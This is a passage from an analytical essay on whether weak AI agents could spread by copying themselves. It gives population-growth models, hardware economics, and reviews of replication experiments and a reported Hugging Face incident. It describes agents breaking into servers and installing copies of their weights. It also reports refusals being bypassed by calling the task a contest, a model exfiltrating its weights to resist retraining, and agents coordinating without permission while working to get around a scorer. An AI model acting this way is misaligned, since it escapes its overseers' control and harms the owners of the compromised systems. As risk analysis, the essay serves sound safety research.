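With *b* at 0.35 and *d* at 0.10, the chance of leaving no lasting population is about 29 per cent for a single escaped copy and about four in a million for ten copies. With *d* at 0.30, the chances are 86 per cent for one copy and 21 per cent for ten. A few failed outbreaks would therefore be weak evidence that replicators can't spread, especially if each began with one or two copies.

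The independence assumption favours the replicators. If the copies look alike, a defender who learns to recognise one can search for all of them. Suppose defenders search every four weeks and the population grows at 0.25 a week between searches. It multiplies by e, about 2.7, in each interval, so it shrinks overall if each search removes more than 63 per cent of copies. With eight weeks between searches, each would have to remove more than 86 per cent. A single large search wouldn't be enough, since a population that lost 99 per cent of its copies would be back to its old size in about 18 weeks.

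### What sets the two rates

A replicator that rents its hardware has to earn more than it spends. Suppose a copy earns *w* a week, pays *c* a week for its machine, and needs a sum *K* to start another copy. If it spends its whole surplus on copying, then

*b* = (*w* − *c*) / *K*

Air and colleagues used a 27-billion-parameter model that runs on a single specialised processor, which cloud companies rent out for $1 to $2 an hour. At $1.50 an hour, *c* is about $250 a week. If starting a copy costs two weeks' rent in advance, *K* is about $500, and a copy must earn about $430 a week for *b* to be 0.35. A competent remote worker could easily earn that in many countries. A copy that earned less than $250 a week couldn't cover its rent and would shut down when its savings ran out.

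The rate wouldn't stay constant. By the same figures, a million copies would pay about $13 billion a year in rent and would have to earn about $22 billion. That many copies doing the same kind of work would push down its price, and banks and police would respond to fraud on that scale. The copies would also need a million suitable processors, which would be hard to rent without attracting attention. If only 10,000 machines were available, replicators that started with ten copies and grew at an initial rate of 0.25 a week would reach 5,000 copies in about 28 weeks, then level off as they ran out of machines.

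Copies that steal hardware pay no rent, but they can multiply only by finding machines to take over. In that case, *b* is the number of suitable machines that a copy finds each week, multiplied by its chance of taking one over and installing itself there. If a copy finds one such machine a week and succeeds a third of the time, *b* is 0.33, close to the value in the table. If it succeeds 6 per cent of the time, *b* is 0.06, and the population would die out even at the lowest *d* in the table.

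In the experiments by Air and colleagues, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. They compare this with the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intrusion, and conclude that copies could appear faster than people could respond by hand. But speed helps only if there are enough machines to take over. If half of the intrusions end within 10 days, *d* is about 0.49 a week, so a copy that succeeds a third of the time has to find about one and a half suitable machines every week to keep the population from shrinking. Only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have the right processors. Air and colleagues think that finding ones that are both reachable and easy to break into is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

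It is also unclear how easily replicators would be detected. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, thinks the covert spread of a current large model would be easy to detect because a replicator moves very large files and keeps expensive processors busy. Air and colleagues are less confident, because moving models between machines is now routine and their agents used several methods of doing it. Neither group tested detection, so both views are judgements. Companies would probably notice a replicator using processors they needed, but they might leave idle machines unchecked for months.

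### Experiments on copying, 2024 to 2026

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) made the first widely discussed claim that AI systems could already copy themselves. The researchers, at Fudan University in Shanghai, gave two open-weight models, each with roughly 70 billion parameters, a scaffold that let them run commands on a computer. They told each system to create a running copy of itself on the same device. In ten trials each, the system built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 succeeded nine times and the one built on Meta's Llama 3.1 five times.

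The task was much easier than the paper's title suggests. Each system started in a folder that held its own code and weights, on an undefended machine with enough processing power for two copies. It didn't have to earn, rent or steal anything. The paper also reports a system that copied itself to avoid shutdown, but the researchers had added code that detected the shutdown signal and told the system to replicate before it was killed. Ten trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate, since five successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 19 and 81 per cent. Many people had doubted that models could follow an instruction to reinstall themselves, and the result showed that they could, sometimes over more than 30 steps.

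*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a wider follow-up study, tested whether 32 AI systems could create a working copy of themselves on a separate device that they could access. Eleven succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The smallest system that succeeded had 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer.

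This result is less alarming for weak AIs than it looks, because weakness makes copying less reliable as well as making each copy less dangerous. The success rate rose from 10 to 70 per cent as the models grew from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters, and no system succeeded if its model scored below about 39 on LiveBench, a general test. That threshold applies to one scaffold and one set of models, and a better scaffold might well lower it.

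RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers more of the steps in self-copying. It has 20 groups of tasks in four areas: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power and money, installing a copy, and keeping it running. Some tasks involve passing the identity checks that banks require or buying computing power from a cloud company. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups. The score was the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. This is lenient, because a model that succeeds on only 7 per cent of attempts scores above 50 per cent.

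The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks performance on 11 of these tasks over time. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The models did best at obtaining computing power and money, and worse at installing copies and keeping them running.

AISI thinks the models it tested were unlikely to replicate in real conditions. Its tasks are simplified, and a real replicator would have to complete the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. If each of four stages independently succeeded 60 per cent of the time, the whole chain would succeed about 13 per cent of the time. A single attempt would therefore probably fail, but a program that could easily try again every day would probably succeed eventually.

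In the most demanding published test, from May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research had agents try to break into a server and install a complete working copy of a model there, along with the software to run it. The agents had general instructions and the name of the target, but had to find the server's weakness themselves. The table leaves out runs in which a model refused the task.

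| Model running the agent | Released or type | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open-weight | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The closed models couldn't copy themselves because Anthropic and OpenAI hold their weights, so they installed the larger Qwen model instead. An agent run by Opus 4.6 would therefore produce weaker agents, which would succeed at Qwen's rate, not at 81 per cent. The success rate of the 27-billion-parameter model matters more for a spreading population because that model copied its own weights.

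Agents usually had more trouble copying themselves than breaking in. The larger Qwen model gained full control of the server in 64 per cent of runs but produced a working copy in only 19 per cent. Air and colleagues attribute most of the failures after the break-in to agents running out of working memory or file transfers timing out, which better scaffolds could fix.

The researchers also tested whether copies could make copies. In one setting, the larger Qwen model's success rate was 19 per cent for the first copy, 9 per cent for the second and 6 per cent for the third. If those rates were independent, an agent with one attempt at each step would complete all three about once in 1,000 tries. In another setting, the researchers started the 27-billion-parameter model on a machine in Canada with a single prompt. It copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours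 and 41 minutes without human intervention. Each agent passed the original prompt to its successor, so the goal came from the prompt and the model didn't need any wish of its own to spread.

The researchers had prepared these targets, however. Each server had one simple weakness, no defences and login details stored where an intruder could find them, and each pointed to the next. The test shows that the copying half of the chain works with a model anybody can download. It doesn't show that *b* would exceed *d* on the open internet, because nobody tested whether the model could find victims, earn money or survive a search.

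Refusals provide little protection. The larger Qwen model refused in 77 of its 124 first-stage runs, but the researchers could often avoid this by describing the task as a contest or a safety test. Anyone with the weights can also train the model not to refuse.

### Whether models try to spread

The ability to replicate matters less if agents never use it without being told to. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025, but other experiments produced attempts under particular conditions. Air and colleagues report that more than half of the models in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* tried to replicate when they had access to a computer cluster and came under operational pressure. In one of the paper's scenarios, the agent's task is to keep its service running, and it notices that its copies are disappearing and that the service is due to be terminated. Making copies is therefore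 close to what the operator asked for.

In another experiment that Air and colleagues cite, Ryan Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of the trials that gave it the chance, compared with 0.5 per cent without that training. This is stronger evidence that the model had an aim of its own, since it was resisting a change that its developer wanted. But the behaviour also depended on a setting that the researchers had built to bring it out.

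AI companies now treat replication as less important than they once did. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, then as a checkpoint, and dropped it from its thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays releases. This may be reasonable if other dangerous abilities arrive earlier, but it leaves fewer people responsible for monitoring *b*.

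### Numbers and coordination in the Hugging Face incident

Nobody has observed a large population of self-copying AIs, but a large group of agents worked together without permission in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The fullest account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher.

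OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some, often those with tasks that were accidentally impossible, found a way to leave messages for one another. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined in. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

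The agents organised themselves quickly. One became a coordinator and sent about 10 per cent of all assignments during its active periods. Agents that received work often divided it and passed parts on. They developed conventions for claiming a job or calling a halt, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the rest. METR found that they reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

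This is good evidence that AI agents can coordinate in a group no one designed, a possibility the growth model leaves out. It also means the number of copies matters less than their ability to find and trust each other.

The incident provides much less evidence about weak AIs, because the agents involved were neither weak nor narrow. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the main driver was a highly capable internal model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's leading general models. The agents also didn't copy themselves. OpenAI started every one of them and paid for the hardware, and activity on the board fell after many of their runs ended. METR's account is also limited, because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

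The agents also shared a mistake. They could produce the answers to their tasks within hours, but they believed the test's scorer would check how they had obtained them, and they spent much of their later work trying to get around this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented it. More than a thousand agents exchanged ideas for days without correcting the error, perhaps because they reasoned alike and had read the same description of the test.

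### Whether numbers can replace ability

Holden Karnofsky, who argued for tool AI in his exchange with Yudkowsky, later made the best-known case that AIs could defeat humanity by numbers alone. It appears on his blog, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He grants that a superintelligent AI might win by outthinking everyone, but thinks the danger doesn't depend on that. His argument goes:

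1. Suppose that around 2036 a company trains an AI that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer.
2. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it. Using estimates by Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the computing power that trained it could run several hundred million copies for about a year.
3. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.
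4. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and do research on running more copies on the same hardware, so their number might reach billions.
5. If they coordinated against people, people would face a rival of similar skill and comparable numbers, which could win.

Karnofsky asks the reader to assume that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and leaves their reasons for later, so his argument is only about whether they could do it.

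He thinks switching off the servers would make the AIs' task harder but wouldn't protect people for long. The AIs could wait and behave well while companies gave them more work. They could recruit people to buy property and servers for them, or falsify a company's records to hide what its machines were doing. Once they held a few safe sites, they could develop weapons there and gain enough power that governments would hesitate to attack.

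Recruiting accomplices and hiding a project from an employer for years take skill at persuasion and deception as well as large numbers, and the plan fails if even a few copies do either badly. More copies can recruit more people, but they also create more ways for the plan to leak.

Karnofsky's AIs aren't weak either, since he expects each to have skills comparable to those of highly paid scientists, software engineers and traders. By Aguirre's criteria they would probably be strong in all three properties, and so already in his strictest tier short of prohibition. Karnofsky's argument refutes the idea that an AI is safe as long as it is no better than a person, but it gives much less support to the idea that agents much less capable than skilled people could take over by copying themselves.

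Karnofsky expects companies to run the copies because the work is profitable, so his argument isn't about rogue replication. At the hardware price used above, 300 million copies would cost about $75 billion a week, or almost $4 trillion a year. Cheaper computing would lower the bill, but rogue agents seem unlikely to be able to pay even a tenth of it. If companies run the copies, the population starts in the hundreds of millions and *b* hardly matters. A regulator worried about this scenario would have to limit how many copies companies run and what those copies can access, as well as how capable each one is.

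He thinks a world in which people are cautious and run few AIs might be more dangerous in some ways, because one AI that copied itself would have little competition for server space. But that AI would also have to acquire everything by itself, and in the growth model its ability to do so depends heavily on the defenders being slow.

Karnofsky's figures treat each copy as another worker, but copies of one model share its mistakes, so they are less useful than the same number of different people. Hintze shows that these shared mistakes would last, because a population that spreads by copying weight files exactly has no inherited differences for natural selection to act on. A method that blocks one copy will keep blocking its descendants until one of them finds a workaround and shares it with the others.

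Hintze looked for ways language models could reproduce with variation. In one, a tiny model writes out a program that trains its successor, and errors in the writing become mutations. Some mutations passed to later generations, and selection improved the models. But when the program was almost all working code, every mutation in the first test was fatal. The models had at most about 1.2 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the smallest models in the copying experiments. For a large model, teaching a successor this way takes billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) and days of computing, which Hintze judges technically and economically infeasible for now.

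Replicators can vary more easily, because an agent can rewrite its own scaffold or download a different model. In a minority of successful runs in the May 2026 test, agents fetched the weights from a public site instead of copying them from their own machine, although nobody had suggested it. Such an agent can also fetch a better model when one appears. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. A population that lasted a year could therefore become considerably more capable without any replicator improving itself, and a regulator could infer little about an agent's successors from a limit on that agent's capability.

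Defenders gain from the same progress, and they have better models and far more hardware. A bank can use the same kind of agents to search its own network for weak points. If replicators run on models several months behind the best, defenders who use current ones should usually find the holes first, as Drexler's plan requires. But many owners of vulnerable machines won't take the trouble to look, and replicators need only those machines.

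Karnofsky doubts that a balance between many AI owners would help. He writes that if AIs in general have different goals from people and are willing to cooperate, what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with people. This objection is serious when the defenders' AIs share the attackers' aims, which is most plausible if they are copies of the same model. It is weaker when a criminal has started the replicators with a written prompt, because an unrelated model guarding a hospital's network has no reason to join them. Defenders therefore have some reason to avoid depending on the models most likely to escape.

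Finally, a population can spread and survive without gaining power, as ordinary computer worms do. Replicators that earned enough to pay for their servers might persist for years as a kind of organised crime, expensive and hard to remove, while elections, armies and courts continued much as before. To take control, they would have to turn money and stolen access into power that people couldn't take back, against governments that would by then be looking for them. That depends on strategy, deception and persuasion, which weak AIs are assumed to lack.

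Competition might even favour replicators with no plan beyond copying themselves. Suppose one group spends its whole surplus on copying and has a *b* of 0.35, while another spends half of its surplus on gaining influence and has a *b* of 0.175. If both start with ten copies and have a *d* of 0.10, the first group would have a million copies after 46 weeks and the second about 320. If machines or income were scarce, the first group would take most of them. Influence might eventually protect the second group by lowering its *d*, if the group survived long enough.

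A population of this kind could still mean a loss of control. A government might be able to remove the last replicators only by shutting down a large part of the world's rented computing. People would then be unable to stop these AI systems, even though the systems had no decisive power over them.
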